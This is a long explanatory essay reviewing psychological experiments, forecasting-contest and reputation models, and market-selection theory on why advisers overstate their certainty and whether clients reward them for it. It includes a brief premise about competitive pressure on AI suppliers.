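# Do Markets Reward Overconfident Experts? Evidence from Media, Finance and Forecasting, and What It Implies for AI

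## The claim and the terms it depends on

People pay experts to judge things they cannot easily judge for themselves, such as which shares will rise, whether a merger will pay off, or who will win an election. They can usually tell how sure an expert sounds, but it is harder to find out how often the expert is right, because the outcome may be years away or nobody has kept count. Psychologists and economists have studied whether people in this position favour experts who are surer than they ought to be, and how this affects the supply of experts.

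Suppose an investor is choosing between two financial advisers. Both expect a company's shares to be higher in five years, but one puts the chance at 95% and the other at 70%. The investor has no record of either adviser's past forecasts and will have to wait five years to see how this one turns out. Even then, a single result will give little evidence of whose estimate was better, since both predicted a rise.

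Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, gave college students a similar choice. The students evaluated two fictional advisers who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to go up. One adviser's probabilities roughly matched the results, and the other's were too extreme. The students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. In Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), Stone explained that people credit a more confident adviser with more correct judgments and more knowledge, "even when that is not the case". Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic.

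Accuracy means how often, or how closely, an expert's judgments match what happens. Expressed confidence is how sure the expert says or appears to be, which may differ from how sure the expert feels. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated expert makes claims with 70% confidence, 70% of them come true. An expert is overconfident when their confidence exceeds their accuracy. The table below shows four hypothetical advisers who have each made 100 yes-or-no predictions, always with the same stated confidence.

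| Adviser | Stated confidence | Correct predictions out of 100 | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 95% | 70 | +25 points |
| Baker | 70% | 70 | 0 |
| Clark | 95% | 80 | +15 points |
| Diaz | 55% | 55 | 0 |

Adams and Baker are equally good at picking shares, but a client who bets heavily on Adams's word thinks the risk of being wrong is one in twenty when it is closer to one in three. Diaz is perfectly calibrated but does little better than a coin flip. Clark is overconfident but still the best picker of the four, so a client who only wants to know which way a share will go should hire Clark over Baker. A client can therefore have good reason to prefer an overconfident expert, but taking the expert's 95% at face value is a mistake, and it costs the most when the client has to decide how much to stake.

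Poor calibration also doesn't prove poor reasoning. The philosopher Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong someone's judgments were but a flawed guide to how rational they were.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Researchers have used "overconfidence" for several different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguished three, with examples from a ten-question quiz. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, as when a student thinks he got five answers right but got three. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's judgment is right. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above it, the group has shown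 overprecision.

To see how these errors relate, Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 easy, medium and hard trivia quizzes. Before and after each quiz, participants estimated the probability of each of the eleven possible scores, both for themselves and for another participant chosen at random. Part of their pay depended on a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast against the outcome. Under this rule, participants could expect to earn the most by reporting what they believed.

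On hard quizzes, participants overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points on average, yet placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores by 0.22 points and placed themselves 0.48 points too high. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know only roughly how well they did, and know even less about how others did. Their guesses therefore fall between the actual score and the score they expected beforehand, and guesses about others fall closer to the expected score. Someone who expected a score of five and got one on a hard quiz might guess two for herself and three for everyone else, overestimating her score but underestimating her rank.

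Overprecision did not reverse in this way, and confidence exceeded accuracy at every level of difficulty. On average, participants were 90.5% confident in ranges that contained the true score 73.1% of the time. The gap was widest before they saw the quiz, when their ranges contained the true score only 55.1% of the time. This stage is the closest to forecasting, because forecasters must also make predictions before they see the evidence.

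Overprecision matters most for the market in advice because clients buy statements about the world, and "95%" is such a statement. An adviser may believe she is the best in the city and still quote ranges wide enough to reflect her uncertainty. Moore and Healy point out that the kinds of overconfidence overlap in one common case, since being too sure of a single yes-or-no answer is both overestimation and overprecision. Excessive certainty can also be sincere, because an expert may not have thought of the ways she could be wrong. Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, traces overprecision to this neglect.

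### How a market could fill with overconfident experts

If most experts in a trade were overconfident, there would be at least three possible reasons. Buyers may have picked the overconfident ones, experts may have learned to talk that way, or overconfident people may have been more likely to enter the trade.

In market selection, customers' choices decide which experts gain money or jobs and which drop out. The economist Alchian (1950) showed in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that this process can work without foresight. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. Survivors may seem to have adapted to their environment, Alchian wrote, when "the environment has adopted them". Similarly, if clients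 go to advisers who sound certain, then advisers who always sounded certain will stay in business without having planned it or changed how they speak.

Alchian also warned against treating survival as evidence of skill. In his example, two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing. Similarly, an adviser's long career is weak evidence of accuracy unless we know how many advisers started out.

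Adaptation is a change in how an existing expert speaks in response to what buyers reward. Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe it among politicians as a confidence "arms race", in which each candidate tries to sound surer than the next. If every candidate ends up at maximum confidence, confidence no longer helps voters tell competent candidates from incompetent ones. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, found a similar escalation in experiments with people selling advice. Adaptation and selection can both fill a market with confident experts, but they call for different remedies. An expert who exaggerates to please buyers can stop when buyers start to value candour, whereas one who is sincerely too sure has to learn better or be replaced.

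Entry can select for overconfidence before any buyer makes a choice. Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, then let each choose which quiz to compete on for a cash prize. The easy quiz drew 107 of them, and the crowding cut their expected winnings to $2.52, against $5.09 for those who chose the hard one. People chose the easy quiz because they believed they would beat the others, not because they overestimated their own scores. Similar sorting may occur in careers. Schulz and Thöni (2016), in *Overconfidence and Career Choice*, measured confidence among 711 first-year students and found it highest in political science, law, economics and business, and lowest in the humanities.

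Still, people in a trade who overrate themselves against others may not be too certain of their forecasts. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, measured both kinds of overconfidence in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada. Students distributed ten coins or tokens over the ranks they might hold in a test. When real money was at stake, most groups ranked themselves higher and became less certain of the ranking. In 22% of the combinations of task, population and condition, people underrated themselves. Of the three routes, entry is therefore the least secure explanation of excessive certainty.

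### The argument, step by step

The argument that markets reward overconfident experts, and will do the same with AI, has five premises, each of which could be false.

1. Buyers see expressed confidence more easily than accuracy. This is likely for a five-year share forecast and unlikely for tomorrow's weather, so it has to be checked trade by trade. Where buyers can look up experts' records cheaply, and do so before they choose, the argument fails at the start.

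2. Confidence raises demand: of two equally accurate experts, the surer one attracts more customers. Buyers who were indifferent, or who leaned towards the more tentative expert, would count against this, and some do lean that way. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, although the difference vanishes when the situation itself is highly certain. Feedback, meaning information that reaches the buyer about whether past advice was right, also matters, since the experiments in *Cheap talk and credibility* found people falling back on the confidence heuristic when it was missing or costly.

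3. Experts who sound less sure either lose business and leave, or learn to sound surer. A trade in which cautious experts kept their customers for as long as anyone else, and in which nobody's manner changed when the rewards did, would refute this.

4. The experts who remain are therefore more overconfident than the pool of people available to do the work. Testing this means scoring those who stayed and those who left on the same kind of question, or scoring the same experts before and after they had customers to please. If the survivors were no worse calibrated, the premise would be wrong even if they were plainly more confident.

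5. Suppliers of AI systems face the same conditions. They compete for users, many of whom cannot check the answers they get. Evidence against would be customers who measure a system's error rate before paying for it, or systems that admit doubt and lose no users by it.

The fourth premise does not follow from the first three without a further assumption, because "more confident" is not the same as "more overconfident". Say that buyers can see only confidence, and that the experts they keep are on average g percentage points more confident than the pool. Say also that, across the pool, each extra point of confidence goes with b extra points of accuracy. The survivors will then be more accurate than the pool by b × g points, and their overconfidence will exceed the pool's by

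(1 − b) × g.

If g is 10 and b is 0.4, the surviving experts are 4 points more accurate and 6 points more overconfident. If b is 1, selection does not change overconfidence. If b is above 1, selection reduces it, which can happen when experts differ widely in skill but all speak with similar caution.

Adaptation is simpler and more harmful. An expert who starts saying 95% instead of 70% without learning anything new has become 25 points more confident but no more accurate, so the whole increase is overconfidence.

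An established economic theory, the market selection hypothesis, predicts the opposite. It holds that competition favours people whose beliefs are correct, because those with wrong beliefs make losing bets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a version of it for complete markets, roughly those in which people can trade on every possible outcome. All else equal, traders who learn from evidence as probability theory prescribes, and who did not rule out the truth from the start, survive at the expense of the rest. In incomplete markets the result can fail. The market in advice is very different from the markets in which the result holds, because advisers with bad beliefs lose their clients' money rather than their own, and clients leave only if they notice the loss and blame the advice.

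### When confidence is worth following

Buyers often have good reason to rely on confidence. People who know more about a question tend to be surer of the answer, so someone who knows nothing about it can gain by deferring to them. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested this with pairs of students who had to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One partner had a good computer-made likeness of the suspect and the other a poor one. They could talk but not show each other the likenesses. Each earned 40p if both picked the right face, 20p if both picked the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

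Partners with the poor likeness chose the right face on 60.49% of trials, compared with 7.04% for people working alone from equally poor likenesses in a pilot study. In a second experiment, which used geometric shapes instead of faces, the better-informed partner reported more confidence and persuaded the other on 85.77% of trials, while the worse-informed partner persuaded the other on 7.93%. The effect was about as strong when pairs communicated by instant messaging as when they talked face to face, so it does not depend on tone of voice or eye contact.

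These pairs shared an interest in being right, and Pulford and colleagues limit their conclusion to such cases. Their counterexample is a used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for at least five more years. The dealer may well know more than the customer, but also wants to sell the car. Most paid experts fall somewhere between the dealer and the helpful partner, because they want the client to do well but also want to be hired.

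People do not always discount confidence when they have reason to. Moore and Bazerman describe an experiment by Tenney, Logg and Moore, who told some participants that they had done very well on a maths test and others that they had done poorly, to raise or lower their confidence. The two groups then did about equally well on the next test. Observers who could bet money on which group would do better bet on the confident group, even though they knew that the experimenters had assigned high or low confidence at random.

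## Economic models of why experts exaggerate their certainty

An expert who knows that an event has a 70% chance of happening can sometimes gain by saying 90%. In economic models, whether she gains depends on what she is competing for and what buyers later find out. In several of these models, she does better by staying close to what everyone already believes.

### Prizes for rank

Start with a forecaster who earns money for accuracy alone. One common scoring rule charges her the squared gap between her forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p and she says r, her expected penalty is

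p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

She cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p, so she should say what she believes.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) adds another motive for exaggeration, the desire to beat a rival. In its model, as described in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), two forecasters judge one event, and each cares about both her own score and a bonus for outscoring the other. The bonus typically gives each forecaster a reason to report a probability closer to zero or one than the one she believes.

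Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the rival honestly forecasts 0.7. The table gives the squared errors of an honest forecast and an exaggerated one.

| Forecast | If the event happens (70%) | If it does not (30%) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 0.9 has the smaller error whenever the event happens, so she beats her honest rival 70% of the time, even though her expected error is larger. If she had also said 0.7, they would have tied. If she knows that her rival will say 0.7, she can win just as often by saying 0.71, which adds only 0.0001 to her expected error. But a rival who anticipates this can say 0.72, and if both care only about winning, they will keep raising their forecasts until both say 1.

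A cautious forecaster can have the most to gain from exaggerating. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and her rival thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she sees a 20% chance of winning. Reporting more than 90% would raise that to 80%, because she would then win if the event happens.

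A forecaster who knows nothing can do fairly well when only first place counts. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) analyzes such a contest between one forecaster who knows the true chance of an event and a rival who knows nothing. If the true chance is 70%, then in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, the informed forecaster reports 100% and the ignorant one picks 0% or 100% at random. The ignorant forecaster wins 40% of the time, and both sound completely certain to a client.

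Lichtendahl and Winkler note that exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, and that a client who adjusts for it properly can still form well-calibrated beliefs. This adjustment works only if forecasters report different numbers when their beliefs differ. If they report 100% whether they believe 70% or 95%, the client can't tell which they believe.

Monroe and colleagues show that a longer contest does not necessarily stop forecasters from exaggerating, even though luck averages out, and that the best forecaster may start to understate her certainty. Suppose she faces at least 32 events and has a 90% chance of being right about each, while her rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. If she honestly says 90%, she wins as long as more than 70% of her favoured outcomes occur, but if she says 70%, she needs only more than 60% of them to occur. She therefore gives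 up some accuracy to protect her lead. A forecaster who is behind has reason to gamble on extreme forecasts instead. Monroe and colleagues found that forecasts are nearly honest when two rivals both think they could win and are unsure enough about each other's forecasts and about the outcomes.

Some competitors do think this way. The winner of a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results said that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the prizes. Witkowski and colleagues proved that if forecasters care only about winning, no rule that picks the winner without using chance can always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of the prize. With many independent events,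 the organiser can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If there are enough events, that person will almost certainly be the most accurate forecaster.

In all these contest models, outcomes become known and someone scores every forecast correctly. Forecasters still exaggerate, because the rewards go to whoever ranks first. A league table of advisers could therefore encourage exaggeration, even though it would give clients the feedback they lack.

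### Wanting to look well informed

Many experts never enter a contest but still care about their reputations. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied an expert who wants an evaluator to believe that her information is good. "Cheap talk" means that her words affect her only through what the evaluator concludes about her. The evaluator hears her report, later sees the outcome, and revises his opinion of her. Even so, Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that under very general conditions she will not truthfully report what she privately knows.

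A numerical example based on the model in Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), *The strategy of professional forecasting*, shows why. The consensus forecast for next year's growth is 2%, but an economist's private research points to 4%. She gives the two equal weight, so her honest forecast is 3%. A client who assumes she is honest can infer that her research pointed to 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she expects her research to look wrong by a full point. If she forecasts 2.5% instead, the client will infer that her research pointed to 3%, which is the growth she expects. She therefore looks better informed if she moves her forecast towards the consensus.

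A client who understands this will stop taking her number literally. She can then credibly tell him whether her research points above or below 2%, but not by how much.

So the model predicts conformity when experts have no special knowledge of their own ability. Hiding the outcome increases that conformity. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) points out that if nobody ever saw the outcome, forecasters who cared only about reputation would always repeat the consensus. This counts against the argument that experts become overconfident wherever accuracy is hard to observe. A lack of feedback leads to exaggeration only if something else rewards it, such as clients who treat confidence as a sign of accuracy.

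Experts who know how good they are may have a reason to exaggerate. More able experts hold extreme views more often because they have stronger grounds for departing from the consensus, so an extreme view is a sign of ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that such experts want to exaggerate if the evaluator expects them to report their overall conclusion. If the evaluator expects them to report only their private information, they still bias their reports towards the consensus, though in some versions of the model the more able experts do so less.

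In one example of their simplest model, the consensus puts the chance of a recession at 10%. An able economist's private signal is right 80% of the time, and a weaker economist's 60% of the time. If the signal points to a recession, the able economist should put the chance at about 31% and the weaker one at about 14%. In the most informative equilibrium, the able economist predicts a recession, and the weaker one sometimes does too, although both expect to be wrong. They do this because a correct recession call helps an economist's reputation a lot, while a failed one hurts it little, since weak economists with the same signal often predict no recession. If a client starts out thinking an economist is equally likely to be able or weak, a correct recession call raises the probability that she is able from 50% to about 68%, while a failed one lowers it only to about 44%. Correctly predicting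 no recession leaves it at about 52%.

Caring about one's standing relative to other experts changes nothing in this model, as long as the experts' errors are independent and the rewards don't all go to whoever looks best. Winner-take-all rewards push forecasts away from the consensus. With many forecasters, those who turn out to be right share the prize, and fewer people share it when the outcome is far from the consensus. In a pure contest, the economist whose honest forecast was 3% would say about 3.2%. Marinovic and colleagues put both motives into one model and found that forecasters are honest only when the two exactly cancel out. Ottaviani and Sørensen thought that the contest theory fitted recent data on forecast errors. The economist is exaggerating a growth figure rather than a stated probability, but she gives her own information more weight than it deserves, just as a sincerely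 overconfident forecaster would.

Audiences can also influence which way experts lean. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005), news outlets want a reputation for accuracy, and consumers use their existing beliefs to judge which outlets deserve one. Outlets therefore slant their reports towards what their audience already thinks. The bias is less severe when consumers get independent evidence of the truth. According to Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006), the theory predicts more bias in stories whose outcomes will not be known for some time. If this carries over to confidence, experts may sound as sure or as doubtful as their audience already is. Competition between independently owned outlets can reduce the bias, whereas in forecasting contests competition causes the exaggeration.

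Sincere overconfidence can also lead to exaggeration. Kawamura (2015), in *Confidence and competence in communication*, modelled an adviser who has more faith in her information than her client does, although both want the same thing. Suppose the right decision is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, and the adviser's information points to 0.7. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the information is correct and a 10% chance that it is worthless, while the client thinks the chance that it is correct is only 60%. She wants him to choose 0.68, but if she reports 0.7 and he believes her, he will choose 0.62. To get him to choose 0.68, she would have to report 0.8. The client anticipates this exaggeration, and in equilibrium her extreme messages carry less information than her moderate ones. The result depends only on their disagreement about her competence, so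 it holds even if the client is the one who is mistaken.

### How long buyers need to catch an exaggerator

Clients who keep count will eventually catch an adviser who overstates her accuracy, but it can take years. Suppose an adviser claims to be right 90% of the time and is really right 70% of the time. Her client starts out thinking that the two figures are equally likely. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds in favour of "70%" by 7/9, because a correct forecast is a little more likely if the adviser's claim is true. Each wrong forecast triples the odds, because an adviser who is right 70% of the time makes three times as many mistakes as one who is right 90% of the time. On average, each forecast adds

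0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154

to the logarithm of the odds. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3, so the client should expect to need about 20 forecasts. If the adviser makes one forecast a quarter, that takes five years.

The size of the exaggeration makes a large difference.

| Claimed accuracy | Actual accuracy | Forecasts needed to expect 20 to 1 | Time at one forecast a quarter |
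|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | 4 | 1 year |
| 90% | 70% | 20 | 5 years |
| 80% | 70% | 107 | 27 years |

Clients can catch gross exaggeration fairly quickly, but an expert who overstates her accuracy by ten percentage points could retire before they have strong evidence of it. How often results come in matters just as much. About three weeks of daily forecasts would expose a weather forecaster who claimed 90% accuracy and achieved 70%.

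Luck can also protect an adviser. If she is right 14 times out of 20, the odds against her claim reach about 22 to 1, but if she is right 15 times they are below 6 to 1. She has an 11% chance of being right 17 times or more, in which case five years of evidence will favour her false claim. A client who initially favoured her claim by 4 to 1 would be only about 5 to 1 against it after 14 correct forecasts out of 20.

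Even these figures are optimistic, because they apply only if every forecast is plainly right or wrong, the client remembers them all, and the forecasts are independent. Five forecasts that all depend on the same housing boom may give the client little more evidence than one.

Many customers also draw conclusions from far fewer than 20 results. *The market for quacks* (Spiegler, 2006) models healers whose treatments have no effect. Rational patients would buy nothing, but the patients in the model reason from anecdotes, so the quacks do good business. If half of all patients recover anyway, and someone hears one story about each of five quacks, there is a 97% chance that at least one story ends in recovery. Customers in this market go wrong even when outcomes are quick and clear, because they read too much into single cases.

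Learning from one's own experience doesn't fully solve the problem either. McGuire (1983) modelled patients who learn to trust doctors after being served well, and found that too many incompetent doctors stay in practice. In this model, even the most competent doctors may oppose efforts to inform patients about quality. In Sandford's *Experts and quacks* (2010), customers learn through repeated dealings, and firms choose whether to invest in expertise. Some quacks always remain, because without them the experts would have too little incentive to stay expert. The share of experts is lower when customers find it costly to switch firms. Both models deal with poor skill rather than stated probabilities, but the same slow learning would protect a skilled adviser who overstated her certainty.

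### When traders bet on their own beliefs

The market selection hypothesis, which holds that competition removes people with wrong beliefs, rests on the same arithmetic, but it doesn't require anyone to keep count. For example, two equally rich traders might bet against each other on a series of events, each with a 70% chance of happening. One trader correctly believes the chance is 70%, and the other believes it is 90%. Each divides her money between the two outcomes in proportion to how likely she thinks they are. Every time an event happens, the accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's falls to 7/9 of what it was, and every time one doesn't, it triples. After 20 events, 14 of which happened, the accurate trader is about 22 times as rich as the other.

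Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a general version of this. Among traders who are equally patient and choose how much to save, those who predict accurately drive out those who don't. Patience matters because a trader with perfect foresight can still lose her place in the market by spending too much. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain that where people can trade on every possible outcome and total resources stay within bounds, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. These results require outcomes to arrive regularly and bets to settle on them. Above all, they require people to stake their own money, which advisers who live on fees don't do.

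Under other assumptions, even traders who stake their own money can survive with wrong beliefs. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that irrationally overconfident traders could come to dominate an asset market. Blume and Easley object that this model takes prices as given. If overconfident traders did dominate, prices would reflect their mistakes, and rational traders might profit from them. But Blume and Easley also find that accurate traders can lose when people cannot trade on every outcome. Optimists may then push an asset's price so high that rational traders prefer to spend more now and save less, which gradually shrinks their share of the market.

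Overconfident traders can survive through luck if there are enough of them. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, illustrates this with a coin tossed t times and 2 to the power t traders, each certain of a different sequence of heads and tails. With ten tosses, one of the 1,024 traders must be right every time. In his full model, which has a continuum of traders, a group with correct beliefs can lose all its wealth to a group whose members are all wrong in different ways, provided that the traders are not very averse to risk. Prices still come to reflect the truth, even though the traders who grew rich were wrong, because their errors cancel out across the group.

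*Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (Kyle and Wang, 1997) presents a model in which overconfidence itself raises a fund manager's profits. Two funds trade on private information, and each fund's trades affect the other's profits. An overconfident manager trades more aggressively than the information warrants. A rival who knows this earns more by trading less, which leaves more profit for the overconfident manager. Kyle and Wang compare this to two firms deciding how much to produce for the same market, where a firm gains if it can commit to producing a lot.

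In a textbook example of two such firms, with profits scaled, each earns 100 if both have realistic managers. If one firm hires a manager who overrates demand by a quarter, he produces more, his realistic rival cuts back, and their firms earn 112.5 and about 56 respectively. If both hire such managers, they earn 62.5 each. Each firm is therefore better off with an overconfident manager whatever the other does, although both would earn more if neither hired one. Kyle and Wang find the same result for their two funds, but only for some values of the model's parameters. In those cases, better feedback would not remove the overconfident managers, because their employers already know they are overconfident and profit from it.

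## Experiments in which advisers compete for customers

The models predict exaggeration when rewards go to whoever ranks first, or when clients treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. Experiments can test whether people behave this way. They need to distinguish the claim that confidence helps an adviser sell from the claim that having rivals makes an adviser more confident.

### Choosing between fictional advisers

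Each fictional adviser in Price and Stone's experiments had judged 24 stocks. According to Wake Forest University, the advisers were right about the same number of stocks, but two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one. If paying clients chose the same way, the overconfident adviser would have twice as many clients as an equally accurate rival.

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone also report that the students' preferences were related to how knowledgeable they thought each adviser was and how many correct calls they credited her with. Many students therefore seem to have misjudged the overconfident adviser's record, which is different from liking a bold manner. A client who made this mistake could lose money by paying a higher fee for the supposedly better record.

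Their third experiment suggested that students who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly than other students did. This is hard to reconcile with Palmeira and Heath's finding that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert. Both results may hold because the two traits differ, but it would be rash to assume that thoughtful customers will avoid overconfident advisers.

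### Selling guesses about people's weight

In the experiments for *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore had volunteers sell advice to other volunteers, so the advisers, unlike fictional ones, could change what they said when customers went elsewhere. A 2009 New Scientist report, reposted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes the game. The buyers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weight from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four advisers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had picked.

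The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on. An adviser who thinks that a man weighs between 70 and 90 kilograms may be tempted to offer a five-kilogram range instead. The narrower range makes her advice look more valuable but less likely to be right, and the buyer learns whether it is wrong only after paying.

In the later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence more than outweighed this. That was partly excusable, because eight rounds are too few to expose most exaggerators. If an adviser claims 90% accuracy but achieves 70%, a buyer who starts out thinking the two figures equally likely should expect, after seven results, to favor the lower one by only about 3 to 1.

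These results don't yet show that competition matters, because confident sellers might do well, and might grow more confident with practice, even without rivals. In a second study, Radzevick and Moore paired each adviser with one customer, who only had to decide whether to buy. The advisers were still overconfident, and confidence still helped them sell, but their advice no longer grew more precise with practice. Overall, advisers with rivals were more overconfident than those without.

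A lone adviser has to persuade the customer that her advice is better than his own guess. If she has three rivals, she has to look better than all of them, because one adviser gets the whole sale, as in the contest models. Confidence therefore helps advisers sell in both markets, but they need more of it when they have rivals.

In a third study the advisers differed in quality, and competition still led to overconfidence. This is a harder test because differences in skill can make confidence informative.

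The experiments are good evidence of adaptation, since advisers changed how they spoke when they had rivals. They are much weaker evidence on whether cautious experts go out of business, because a volunteer who sold nothing lost only some money.

### Exaggeration by the adviser who is losing

Competition doesn't affect all advisers equally. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017), two advisers competed for a client who was looking for a coin in a black or a white urn. At the start of each round, the client chose which adviser's advice to follow. Both advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares was the probability that the coin was in the black urn. Each adviser gave advice on a ten-level scale, from certainly black to certainly white, and then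 everyone saw what was in the opened urn.

Researchers can calculate from the grid how confident an adviser should be, which is possible in few field settings. On average, advisers claimed more certainty than the grid justified, especially when the client had picked their rival. They were most overconfident when the client ignored them even though they had the better recent record. In most of the experiments a computer played the client and the rival, but the pattern was the same in 16 groups of three real people. It also appeared among advisers who received a fixed payment however often the client chose them, so people will exaggerate to gain influence even when it earns them no extra money.

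The effect of being ignored was small, however, and most of the overconfidence in this game was present whether or not the adviser was losing. In the best-fitting statistical model, the coefficient for the client's choice was about a tenth the size of the term for general overconfidence. About a third of the advisers instead became more confident when the client chose them.

Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, worked out what an adviser should do in a similar game if she cares only about being chosen. Their client gives each adviser a weight, with the two weights adding up to 1, and follows the adviser with the larger one. After each round, the second adviser's weight becomes

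w₂c₂² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²),

where w₁ and w₂ are the old weights and c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities that the advisers gave to the colour that won. The client therefore rewards confident advice that proves right and punishes confident advice that proves wrong.

Suppose the chosen adviser has a weight of 0.8, the ignored one has 0.2, and both know that black has a 40% chance of winning. The chosen adviser honestly says 40%. The table shows what the ignored adviser can achieve.

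| Ignored adviser's stated chance of black | Her new weight if black wins (40%) | Her new weight if white wins (60%) | Chance that she takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (honest) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 10% (exaggerates the evidence) | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 90% (contradicts the evidence) | 0.56 | 0.01 | 40% |

If both advisers are honest, they give the same advice and the client has no reason to switch. Exaggerating in the direction of the evidence doesn't help the ignored adviser enough, because the chosen adviser also leans that way. She has to contradict her rival and hope to get lucky, like the forecaster who gambles because she is behind. If she fails, her weight falls almost to zero, which makes a comeback much harder. The chosen adviser does best by giving moderate advice that stays close to the truth.

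Kurvers and colleagues then tested whether people would fall for this. In seven experiments, 802 people played the client for 20 rounds, each time hiring one of two programmed advisers. One always reported the evidence honestly. The other was honest when hired, but when it was not hired and the evidence was weak, it recommended the opposite colour with medium confidence. Although its advice was never more likely to be right than the honest adviser's, it won more clients as the rounds went on, whether people decided individually, by anonymous majority vote or after group discussion. The Conversation's *Why we still fall for influencers, salesmen and politicians who lie* puts this adviser's success at winning and keeping individual clients at up to 80%.

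These clients saw both advisers' recommendations and every result, so an honest adviser can lose to a dishonest one even when clients have complete feedback. But the dishonest adviser gained by standing out while expressing medium confidence, and clients might have responded differently to an adviser who only overstated her certainty. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested the effect of overconfidence more directly, comparing the confidence heuristic with the hypothesis that overconfidence reduces an adviser's credibility.

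### Strategic or sincere

An adviser who says she is 95% sure when she should say 70% may be exaggerating, or she may believe it. Radzevick and Moore's comparison of the two markets helps distinguish these explanations. Having rivals does not make a photograph easier to judge, so advisers who reported their true beliefs should have been about equally confident with and without them. The extra confidence under competition was a response to the market. Advisers who each had one customer were still overconfident, but they may have been sincere. Their overconfidence resembles the overprecision that Moore and Healy found in people who had nothing to sell.

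The same reasoning applies to the urn game. Advisers saw the grid for only half a second and may have misread it, which could explain some of their general overconfidence. But their misreadings would not depend on whom the client had just picked.

Advisers may respond to competition without doing so deliberately, though. Moore and Bazerman cite William von Hippel and Robert Trivers, who argue that people convey claims more convincingly when they believe them. If so, an adviser could gain by deceiving herself first. Moore and Bazerman also doubt that people always have a settled belief to report. Someone who seems wildly overconfident about a single answer may seem less so when asked for the probability of each of many possible answers.

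Researchers could separate exaggeration from sincere error by asking the same adviser for two confidence figures, one for the client and one in private, with pay for the private figure set by a scoring rule. If she tells the client 95%, privately says 85%, and is right 70% of the time, then 10 percentage points of her overconfidence are exaggeration and 15 are sincere error. An adviser who has deceived herself would give the same figure both times, so this method would count all her overconfidence as sincere error.

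Other research also suggests that some exaggeration is deliberate. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, cite Van Zant (2022) and Anderson and colleagues (2012) as evidence that people make overconfident statements at least partly as a strategy to influence how others see them. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, cite Van Zant, Radzevick and Moore, and Haran and colleagues (2022) for the point that customers rely on an adviser's confidence even when the adviser has inflated it to influence them.

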